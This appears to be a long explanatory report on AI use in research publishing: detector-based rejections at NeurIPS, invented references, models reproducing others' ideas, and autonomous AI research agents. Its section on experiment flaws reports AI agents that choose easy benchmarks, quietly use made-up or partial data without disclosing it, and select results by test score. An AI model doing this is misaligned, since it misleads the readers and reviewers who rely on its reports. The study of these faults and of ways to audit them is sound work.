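The track was harsher on authors whose declarations disagreed with the detector. Suppose two papers score 60%, and one author declares some AI editing while the other declares none. Only the second paper is rejected, without appeal. That is fair if the detector is right, because the declaration was false, but if the detector is wrong, the rejection punishes an author who told the truth. The condition about other rejected papers has a similar weakness, since a detector that misclassifies an author's style in one paper will probably do so again in the next.

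### What an appeal had to show

The 123 authors had until 15 June 2026 to send a link to an online version of the paper with its version history. They had to identify three checkpoints:

1. A version from before any AI edits, showing that they had developed the substance of the paper without AI.
2. The version immediately after the most substantial AI edits.
3. The paper as submitted.

They also had to show that the AI edits added no substance missing from the first version, and that their own later edits showed they had checked the AI's changes properly. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence if it was well motivated. NeurIPS does not appear to have published the results of the appeals, so outsiders can't tell how often papers scoring between 80% and 90% had complied. Those results would have been a much better test of the detector than ten passages.

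The rule limits how much of the wording can come from a model, while the three checkpoints in the appeal establish whether the ideas came from the author. An author who wrote a rough but complete draft and had a model rewrite every sentence could document all three checkpoints, even though that much rewriting is hard to describe as peripheral.

The chairs put the burden of proof on authors because they thought the research community should not have to do the work of telling careful users of AI from careless ones. That makes sense for authors who knew they were relying heavily on AI, but it is harder on someone who wrote alone in an offline editor and kept only the final file. That person has no AI edits to point to and may have no draft history to show. In the policy, the chairs asked authors for a statement about AI use and an attestation, but did not tell them to keep their drafts.

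Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection*, written about students, compares a flag to a metal detector's beep, which is not grounds for arrest. It recommends checking the revision history and asking the writer to explain. The chairs did something similar for the 123 papers but not for the 178.

*AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, invited authors to talk to him about ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected. He met with authors from seven of the papers and asked about the problem they were studying, their notation and their claimed results. For three papers, the authors could not answer basic questions. All ten papers were rejected. Shah had picked papers that were already in trouble, so the proportion is weak evidence about submissions in general. But a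 conversation can show whether authors understand their paper even when no drafts survive. It also takes an editor's time, and a live interview in English would be hard for some authors already burdened by a language rule.

### How often Pangram flags people's own writing

Independent tests mostly support the low false positive rate that the chairs relied on. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago researchers audited four detectors, including Pangram. They suggest that an institution first set a "policy cap", such as flagging at most 0.5% of human writing, and then compare detectors at that level. Chicago Booth reports that only Pangram met the researchers' standard on text from all four models tested.

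Later tests have been larger. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents. One of the paper's twelve authors works at Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), version 3.2 flagged none of 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015.

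NeurIPS used version 3.3.2, and none of these tests involved long papers split into 100-word windows. Detectors are generally less reliable on short texts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported significantly different false positive rates for native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. The chairs published results for the 2022 FAccT papers only with the default windows.

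Requiring flags on 80% or 90% of the windows protects authors against random mistakes. If a paper has 60 windows and each has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, a score of 90% will almost never occur. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because one person's style runs through the whole paper. Even so, if the false positive rate for whole papers were 0.1%, about one paper among 969 would be wrongly flagged. It is very unlikely that many of the 178 rejected papers contained no AI writing.

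### Edited text and borrowed ideas

The evidence is much less reassuring for authors who wrote their own text and then had a model edit it, as the rule allowed. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the same older abstracts, giving it only the abstract, and Pangram flagged 64.4% of the edited versions. The prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, so the editing went beyond correcting grammar.

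Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *IdeaLens* that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human-written essays after a model had made minor corrections to them, and 94.3% after a full rewrite that preserved the content.

| Test of Pangram on human writing edited by a model | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, all permitted edits | Ten 100-word passages | None |
| Rajendhran and colleagues, minor corrections | Essays | 54.6% |
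| Karr and colleagues, improved prose | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 64.4% |
| Rajendhran and colleagues, rewriting with the same content | Essays | 94.3% |

The difference between the first two rows is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were 54.6%, the probability of all ten passages going unflagged would be less than 1 in 2,000. The tests used different versions of Pangram, texts and instructions to the editing model, and possibly different thresholds. Pangram also has a label for AI-assisted text, and results depend heavily on whether researchers count it as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false positive rate on essays was very low for its "AI" label but much higher when "mixed" results were also counted.

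The two larger studies make the chairs' ten passages look like a weak guarantee, especially for an author who ran the entire paper through a chatbot section by section. They don't show that half of the authors who corrected their grammar with a model would have failed the NeurIPS check, because to fail, a paper needed flags on most of its windows, and each flag required a probability above 0.75.

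A detector score is even weaker evidence of who had the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues had models write documents from increasingly detailed human plans. Even when the model had a complete human outline and instructions to add nothing, Pangram flagged 92.4% of the results. They then had 17 computer science students and academics write 50 stories from outlines of generated stories, without seeing the originals. Pangram flagged 8% of these, although every plot came from a model. In both experiments, it correctly classified most texts by who wrote the words.

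Measuring wording suits the NeurIPS rule but does not address the chairs' worry about credit. A paper would normally pass if a human wrote it around a borrowed thesis, and fail if it was generated from an original one. Pangram also misses some generated text, so a low score does not prove that the author wrote the paper.

Researchers are starting to build tools that look for AI-generated ideas rather than AI-generated prose. Rajendhran and colleagues' detector, IdeaLens, reduces a document to an outline of what it argues or narrates and judges the outline. It flagged 68% of the 50 stories that people wrote from AI ideas and 6.8% of the documents that models wrote from complete human outlines. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models to judge the ideas and the prose separately. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the ideas correctly in 90% of cases, compared with 87% for IdeaLens. The evidence on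 human writing with AI ideas still comes from those 50 short stories, which is not enough to justify rejecting a position paper on suspicion that its thesis came from AI.

### When a flag justifies rejection

Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, worked through the chairs' decision with a small model. Some authors write their own papers, and the detector almost never flags them. Others delegate both the thinking and the writing, and a third group has its own ideas but has AI write them up. Because the detector flags nearly everyone in the last two groups, the probability that a flagged author delegated the thinking is approximately

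d / (d + w),

where d is the share of all authors who delegate both and w is the share who delegate only the writing. If d is 40% and w is 20%, the probability is two-thirds.

Whether to reject then depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, rejection makes sense only when the probability that the paper is unacceptable exceeds two-thirds, which is exactly the probability in this example. Raising w to 25% lowers the probability to 62%, which is too low to justify rejection. If a wrongful rejection is three times as bad, the probability has to exceed 75%. Hullman made up the shares to show which assumptions matter, and nobody knows the real ones.

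A more accurate detector would barely change the answer, because both groups submit generated text. But Hullman's model treats authors who delegate only the writing as acceptable, and the NeurIPS rule does not. Her calculation is therefore a better test of whether the rule is worth having than of whether the chairs enforced it correctly. She also describes the rejected papers as ones that Pangram detected as fully AI-generated, but with the smaller windows, only about 21 submissions scored 100%. She leans towards the chairs' side because she doubts that discouraging AI writing currently harms science as much as reviewing many questionable papers does.

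How far a detector's flags can be trusted also depends on how many papers break the rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant papers. If 1% of papers break the rule, the detector catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 198 others. If 5% do, it catches 800 and wrongly flags 190.

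Violations were probably far more common at the position track. If 30% of the 969 submissions broke the rule, the same detector would correctly flag about 233 papers and wrongly flag about seven. But compliant papers include those that a model copy-edited, which the rule permitted. If Pangram gave high scores to 10% of all compliant papers, it would wrongly flag about 68. The fairness of the NeurIPS rejections depends mostly on how often Pangram flags permitted editing, which the chairs estimated from ten passages.

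Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that a conference choose its tolerated rate of false accusations before seeing any cases, tell the accused what it tested, and never impose a sanction based only on a detector's report. The NeurIPS chairs published their thresholds and tests, which is more than most venues do, but they rejected 77 papers based only on a detector's score.

### Writing as thinking, and authors who write in a second language

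Another defence of the rule is that writing is part of thinking. Authors may notice that a conclusion doesn't follow when they type "therefore", or that an objection succeeds when they try to state it fairly. If a model supplies fluent transitions, they can miss both problems. Hullman makes this argument most directly about education, where she thinks it is "very hard to teach someone to think" unless they write down their own ideas. She does not extend it to research in general, where she believes people mostly care about who controlled the ideas.

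Research on writing gives the argument some support. Rajendhran and colleagues base their separation of ideas from wording on Flower and Hayes's 1981 model, which distinguishes planning a text from putting the plan into words. But in that model, writers keep planning as they write, and they change their goals because of what they learn while writing. This seems to matter especially for position papers, which may have no experiments to support their claims if the reasoning is poor. However, the NeurIPS chairs did not rely on this argument, and neither they nor Hullman measured whether people who write their own papers argue better.

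The main objection is that limits on AI writing most burden people who write in a second language. In the clearest version, Karr and colleagues argue that an institution can either ban AI editing and "deny legitimate support to multilingual and novice writers", or allow editing and enforce its limits with detectors that often flag permitted edits. Their experiment did not include multilingual writers, so it supports the point about detectors better than any claim about how much worse those writers fare.

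Older detectors did often mistake these writers' work for machine-written text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes the best-known result, from 2023. Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The misclassified essays used more predictable wording, which those detectors treated as a sign of machine writing.

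*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) examined 135,389 pairs of academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. It measured false positives on the pairs from before ChatGPT. Across 13 publicly available detectors, the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised the rate from 25.2% to 31.6% on one detector and lowered it from 16.7% to 7.6% on another. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram, and one of them works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The results are a good reason not to generalise from one detector to another in either direction.

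The study also points to an unfairness that no detector can fix. The NeurIPS rule allows an author to pay an editor to rework every paragraph, because a person makes the changes, but an author who can't afford an editor and gets the same changes from a chatbot may have to defend the paper with a version history.

The rule did allow proofreading and light copy-editing, which cover much of the help that second-language authors need. The argument that writing is thinking gives no reason to forbid translation, because somebody who drafts a paper in Korean has already chosen every claim and worked through every transition before a model puts it into English. The Korean draft would make an excellent first checkpoint in an appeal, but the chairs would need somebody who could read it, and their instructions did not mention drafts in other languages.

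## Checking references, ideas and results that a model produced

Conferences and preprint servers can look for faults in a paper's content instead of using AI detectors to estimate who wrote its sentences. Such faults count against the authors whoever wrote the text. Anyone can look up a reference and find that the cited paper doesn't exist. It takes much more work to discover that a method is someone else's or that an experiment used the wrong data, and the evidence is often in files that the authors never submitted.

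### Invented references

When a language model supplies a reference without looking it up, the result will look like a reference but may be wrong. The model may pair real authors with a title they never used, or add an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper.

Such a reference can get into a paper when an author only wanted help with formatting. The NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that this can happen when an author gives a model a partial description of a source and asks for a BibTeX entry, the format most AI researchers use for their reference lists. That author may have read the real paper closely. But authors can also ask a model to write the related work section and keep whatever sources it supplies, in which case they cite work that nobody on the team has read.

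Much of the publicity about invented references came from GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells an AI detector and a citation checker. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers under review and found 50 with at least one invented reference. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and most of them missed the problem. A month later, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported 100 confirmed cases among 4,841 papers. They give the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, about 1.1% either way.

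GPTZero doesn't count misspellings, dead links or missing page numbers, since people make those mistakes too. Its software flags any reference it can't find online, including genuine but obscure ones, so a person checked each case before the company published it.

Some of the NeurIPS references were obviously fake, with authors called "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". One paper contained 13 of the 100 references, but GPTZero's own AI detector did not label the paper's text as generated or even as mixed, so a conference that checked only the wording would have missed the problem.

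Other cases look more like clerical errors. For two of the ICLR papers, both with average ratings of 8 out of 10, the example GPTZero published was a citation of a real paper with false names in the author list. One NeurIPS team replied that it had made a mistake in generating a reference and supplied the correct one, which had the same first author as the invented version but a different title, co-authors and identifier.

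GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but an independent audit suggests that its NeurIPS figure is too low. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the final versions of accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They counted a reference only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong. At NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025, about one paper in twenty had at least two likely cases. The audit also found likely cases in award-winning papers, and rates at several of the conferences had risen since ChatGPT's release.

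Usually fewer than 1% of the references were false, but papers cite so many works that even a low rate affects many papers. If a paper has 50 references and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being false, the paper has a 22% chance of containing at least one false reference and about a 2.6% chance of containing two or more. In practice, some papers have five or more, so the errors are not independent.

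GPTZero's ICLR figure is harder to interpret. If the rate of 50 in 300 held across all 19,525 submissions, more than 3,200 would have had an invented reference, but Esau and colleagues predicted only that they would find hundreds. They do not explain how they chose the 300 papers. Reviewers rated most of the affected papers poorly (only five of the 50 averaged 5 or higher), so the worst papers may have been over-represented.

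### What ICLR and ACL did about them

ICLR responded while reviewers were still discussing the 2026 submissions. It announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive, undisclosed use of language models, and that it considered invented references a violation of its code of ethics. It would use AI detectors only to select papers for examination by area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers. It would act only if the chairs found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to nonexistent papers. In contrast, the NeurIPS position paper track later rejected 77 papers on a detector's score alone.

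ICLR explains in its retrospective that it enforced its policy on authors largely by looking for invented references. Software extracted the references from each submission and checked them against bibliographic databases and a web search. It made many mistakes, such as flagging a real paper because the authors had translated its title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then rechecked them all, so at least three people looked at each paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed case and let the authors appeal.

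The organisers had promised a transparent update on the rejected papers, but the retrospective gives only a total of 779 desk rejections for all reasons, about 4% of submissions. Invented references "partially" explain why that was higher than in earlier years. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some perhaps because they expected to be caught, so even a separate count of rejections for invented references would not have shown how common they were.

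ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, but the organisers mostly punished false references. Disclosing the use of a model did not excuse an author from checking the references it produced. An author who secretly took a hypothesis from a model was unlikely to be caught if the cited papers were real.

ACL considered references to non-existent work a violation "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". During final checks for its 2026 conference, it found more than 100 accepted papers with such references and desk-rejected them, although they had passed peer review and some authors might already have booked their travel. As at ICLR, software found the suspicious references and people confirmed them. ACL's executive later decided that the affected papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

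Rejecting a paper at that stage is a heavy penalty for a garbled author list, but ACL acted only on references to works that did not exist. Checking earlier would have saved authors and reviewers a lot of work. Russinovich and colleagues paid about $0.04 per paper in one large scan. At that rate, scanning all the ICLR 2026 submissions would have cost less than $800, though having people confirm the results would have cost more.

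### The one-year ban at arXiv

Researchers in AI, mathematics and physics usually post their papers on the preprint server arXiv, often before a conference has reviewed them. Under arXiv's code of conduct, each author is fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, warned that authors could be banned for a year over unchecked model output, according to Research Information.

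The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Invented references count as such evidence, as do comments a model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Such a comment is much more worrying than a wrong author list, because the numbers beside it may be made up.

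According to Analytics Insight, a moderator must flag the problem and a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. It also reported that, after the ban, authors would need a reputable peer-reviewed venue to accept each new paper before they could post it. By July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was describing a milder rule. He told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

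Sigurðsson also said that arXiv uses an algorithm to identify suspect papers, and that readers can complain about those it misses. All co-authors normally share responsibility, unless somebody added them without their consent. If a member of a collaboration with thousands of authors posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv lets the collaboration identify and punish that person, but arXiv may also suspend the person itself.

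Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education. Sigurðsson's account partly supports that doubt. The number of submissions held back for review has risen even faster than the rejection rate, which strains staff and volunteer moderators. He thinks there are enough detection tools, but testing and installing them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date as models and authors' habits change.

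A ban for one invented reference is based on the assumption that authors who did not check their references probably did not check the rest of the paper. That suspicion is reasonable when a related work section is full of placeholder author names such as "Jane Doe", but less so when a team ran its experiments carefully and let a chatbot format the bibliography. A reader can tell these cases apart by looking for a real paper close to the false reference and checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it. If it does, the authors probably made a formatting error. If there is no such paper, the claim has no source, and the authors may not know the earlier work they are comparing their contribution with.

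Many disclosure rules treat help with finding literature the same as help with formatting references. ICLR's 2027 policy, for example, only recommends disclosure for both, although a mistake in finding literature is a research failure and a formatting mistake is usually a proofreading error.

Reference checkers will also become less informative as authors start running them before submission. An author can replace every invented reference with a real paper on the same topic without reading any of the replacements. The list would then pass a check for existence, and a reviewer would have to open the papers to notice that they don't support the claims.

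### Ideas that come from somebody else's paper

Even if every reference in a paper is real, the most important one may be missing. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, investigated how often research ideas from a language model are reworded versions of published work. They asked 13 experts in natural language processing to examine 50 generated documents:

- 36 were new research proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written on topics the experts knew well. Each expert received five proposals and chose three to evaluate.
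- Four were proposals that an earlier study by Si and colleagues had published as examples.
- Ten were example papers from The AI Scientist, an AI research agent, meaning a system that carries out several stages of a study with little human direction.

Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume plagiarism and search for the source, whereas reviewers normally assume that a paper is its authors' own work. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. For every document that scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed sources' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

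The source authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases where the authors could not be reached, the figure was 36%. The experts considered only two documents completely original. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples, which developers had chosen to show what their systems could do. The other seven were among the 36 new proposals (19%).

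Telling experts to presume plagiarism may have made them too willing to find it. Source authors lowered four scores by two points or more, and the confirmed figure includes those corrections. A more serious limitation is that the experts did not examine any proposals written by people. Human researchers also recombine earlier methods and overlook earlier papers, so the study can't show that models do this more often. But it does show that a researcher who adopts a model's proposal has a substantial chance of also adopting someone else's method.

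One of the clearest cases was a proposal, from Si and colleagues' study, for estimating how uncertain a language model is about an answer. An existing method by Lin and colleagues has the model answer the same question several times, measures how similar each pair of answers is, and puts the results in a "weighted adjacency matrix". The proposal described a "resonance graph". A weighted graph and its adjacency matrix contain the same information, and the other steps also matched one to one. Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. Reviewers in the original study had missed it, probably because they were judging novelty and feasibility, not looking for a source.

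Text-similarity software compares wording, so it can't detect this kind of copying. Suppose one paper contains the sentence "We store the similarity of each pair of answers in a weighted adjacency matrix" and another has "Responses that agree are joined by stronger links in our resonance graph". The sentences describe the same operation but share only the word "in". If the software counted matches that loose, it would flag nearly every paper in the field.

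Gupta and Pruthi tested automatic checks on an easier problem, in which each proposal was copied from a single source. They had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do so. The table shows how many of the copies each model detected, depending on the help it had.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
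| The proposal and the paper it came from | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The plagiarism checker Turnitin detected none of the copies in a smaller set of 36. OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers but was not designed to detect plagiarism, also detected none. For the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, OpenScholar suggested the true source only once, and Turnitin never did.

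The models could usually recognise a copy once they had the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. If a proposal uses new names for everything, searching for those names won't lead to the source. All the test proposals were copies, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the percentages don't show how often the checks would wrongly flag original work. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may search much better.

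ACL advises authors to look for earlier sources of any idea a model gives them. Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest that authors should search for the model's own terms and also for what the method does, described in the vocabulary of several neighbouring fields. The results also strengthen the case for disclosing help with ideas, because experts who were looking for a source found one that reviewers had missed. A reviewer who knows that the central idea came from a model has a reason to look for a source too.

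An author can write the whole paper and still take the "resonance graph" from a chatbot. If they explain it in their own words and cite only real papers, an AI detector, a reference checker and Turnitin could all find nothing wrong.

### Flaws in experiments that a model ran

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for flaws in experiments run by two AI research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the agents could not have seen it in their training data. Each example was a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject it. The agents had to develop a method for predicting the rule's decision and write a paper about it.

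The researchers tested for four faults:

**Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each agent was asked to choose four datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18.0% of the time when it had no information about earlier results, but 47.1% of the time when it was given the best previous score on each dataset.

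**Data leakage** happens when information from the test data gets into training, so the final score no longer measures performance on new examples. The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly should score about 80%, so a much higher score is suspicious.

Neither agent trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or made up new data in five of its 20 runs, and scored 100% in three of those five. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two of its 20 runs. It did not disclose this in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out of its papers too.

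To test whether the agents misused metrics, the researchers let them choose between two equally valid metrics for scoring a method, after making one of them less favourable. Neither agent consistently chose the more favourable metric. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric came first in the instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 used neither metric in 16 of 40 runs.

Researchers are supposed to choose between versions of a method using separate validation data and run the test once at the end. If they choose by test score instead, the winning score will be partly luck. Suppose five versions all have a true accuracy of 70% and a researcher tests each on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 71.7% on average. An agent can try 100 versions much more easily than a person can, and the best of those would score about 73.6% on average,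 even though all 100 are equally accurate.

To test for this, Luo and colleagues gave each agent's selection mechanism five finished experiments. At first, the experiment with the best training and validation results also had the best test result, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it 82.0% of the time. When the researchers reversed only the test results, the agent chose that experiment 31.5% of the time. It chose the one with the worst training and validation results, which it had never chosen before, 49.0% of the time. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

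These rates come from two 2025 systems on one artificial task, so they don't show how often current agents make the same mistakes. The more lasting problem is that the finished papers could leave out what had happened. If a paper reports 100% accuracy on a benchmark without mentioning that the agent replaced the data, even a better reviewer may not notice the replacement.

### What logs and code reveal

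Luo and colleagues measured how much more an auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find with access to the agent's code and its logs of every step and result. For each fault, the auditor judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
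| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance overall. Once the auditor had the code, leakage became the easiest fault to detect, because the code shows which data the program used for training. To detect selection by test score, the auditor could compare the reported experiment with all the experiments the agent had run but left out.

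The agents in the test had not produced enough cases of leakage and metric misuse, so the researchers added these faults to existing projects by hand. These added faults may have been easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The study did not include human reviewers, who might have done better than Gemini when given only the paper.

Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions have one of these faults. At the measured rates, the auditor would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged submissions would have a fault. A conference could use it to decide which papers need a closer look, as ICLR used its reference checker, but not to reject papers automatically.

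Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code for research that an AI system carried out autonomously. Journals and conferences also have good reason to ask for these records when people wrote the paper and a model wrote only the evaluation. In the earlier example of a script that silently skipped crashed runs, a reviewer could find the mistake by comparing the number of runs in the log with the number included in the average.

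Logs are less useful against authors who want to deceive. When Luo and colleagues planted data leakage in a project, they also edited its logs to match, and a dishonest author could do the same to hide a fault. Authors could also run the failed experiments elsewhere and submit only the records of the successful one. A conference could make such deception harder by having the agent's software send its logs directly to an independent server as the work happens, but this would be hard to arrange for researchers who move between a chatbot, a code editor and their own machines.

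## Papers whose research was done by an AI system

Rules that separate help with writing from help with research are based on the assumption that a person did whatever the model did not. That assumption fails when one AI research agent supplies the idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. A task-by-task disclosure would then list the agent for every task. Readers learn more from being told what people did, such as who chose the topic, who discarded the failed attempts and who checked the remaining paper.

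### From idea to manuscript in The AI Scientist

The best-known agent of this kind is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. Sakana AI introduced it in a preprint and later released a more independent second version. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe both versions in the journal *Nature*. The system works only on machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. It goes through four phases:

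1. It builds up an archive of research ideas within a field that the user names. Each idea has a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for the experiments. The system searches the literature and drops ideas that closely resemble published work.
2. It writes the code, runs the experiments, plots the results and takes notes after each experiment.
3. It fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It searches for papers to cite over 20 rounds, and writes down a reason for including each one.
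4. An automated reviewer scores the finished paper using the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines.

In the first version, a person supplies working code for a simple training run and the system modifies it. The second version writes code from scratch, in four stages: a working prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see which matter. In each stage, the system tries many variants in parallel. If a variant's code crashes, the system marks it as buggy and may try to repair it later. If the code runs, another model inspects the plots for faults such as missing labels. At the end of the stage, a model picks the most promising variant as the starting point for the next. Luo and colleagues examined this kind of selection and found that test results swayed it.

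The automated reviewer is more lenient than its accuracy suggests. Lu and colleagues compared its verdicts with ICLR's real decisions using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that it also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. On papers from 2025, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training, it scored 66%. Human reviewers scored the same against each other in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, but they made the opposite mistakes:

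| Reviewer | Accepted papers that had been rejected | Rejected papers that had been accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% |

Lu and colleagues rely on this reviewer for their finding that the system's papers improve with each generation of language models. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers in the right order, so the trend may well be real. But a good score from a lenient reviewer is weak evidence that a particular paper deserves publication.

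### The ICLR workshop trial

Lu and colleagues therefore also had people review three of the papers, which they submitted to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". The workshop invited papers on negative results and other limitations of deep learning. The conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the trial in advance, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

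One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper because it had decided beforehand to withdraw any that passed. It did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before researchers had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating such work.

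The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each have a 70% chance, about two will get in on average, and at least one will get in 97% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore a little worse than three typical submissions would do. The trial was the first to show that a paper with no human-written sentences could pass peer review, but it did not show that the system was as good as the workshop's human authors. The team's own researchers also reviewed the papers and thought that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

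The people involved did not edit the ideas, code or text, but they kept only the most promising outputs at each stage. They picked the final three papers by checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but the filtering determined which papers were submitted. Discarding every paper whose code doesn't match its claims is what a supervisor does, and a reviewer who sees only the selected papers cannot tell how many others failed.

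Under ICLR's 2027 policy, researchers submitting a paper whose research was done by an AI system would list nearly every task as one for which they had used AI and describe how they checked the output. ICLR does not ask how many other papers they discarded, and most disclosure rules have no natural place for that information.

### What newer systems do

The workshop papers came from models that are now well out of date. Two recent surveys describe how far automation has spread since. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, describe systems that connect reading, hypotheses, planning, experiments and analysis so that each result informs the next decision. They expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, reports that laboratories have confirmed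 findings from several AI systems. In biomedicine, though, the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal", because each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

Mathematics has moved faster because checking a candidate solution can take very little work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results from an internal model, each solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. The model generated the arguments, and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. The model also translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At OpenAI's list prices, the computation needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

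Anthropic published an even more automated case the same month. An employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. The model's first 650 ideas failed. After a second request, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. It raised the known minimum share of these zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

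The employee mostly contributed encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result, wrote its own paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians did so, and two outside experts examined the paper at short notice. The person who started the research did not have the expertise to judge whether the result was right, but a rule that makes users responsible for checking would have required it. A researcher without mathematicians as colleagues would have had to find them elsewhere.

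### Agents4Science and its checklist

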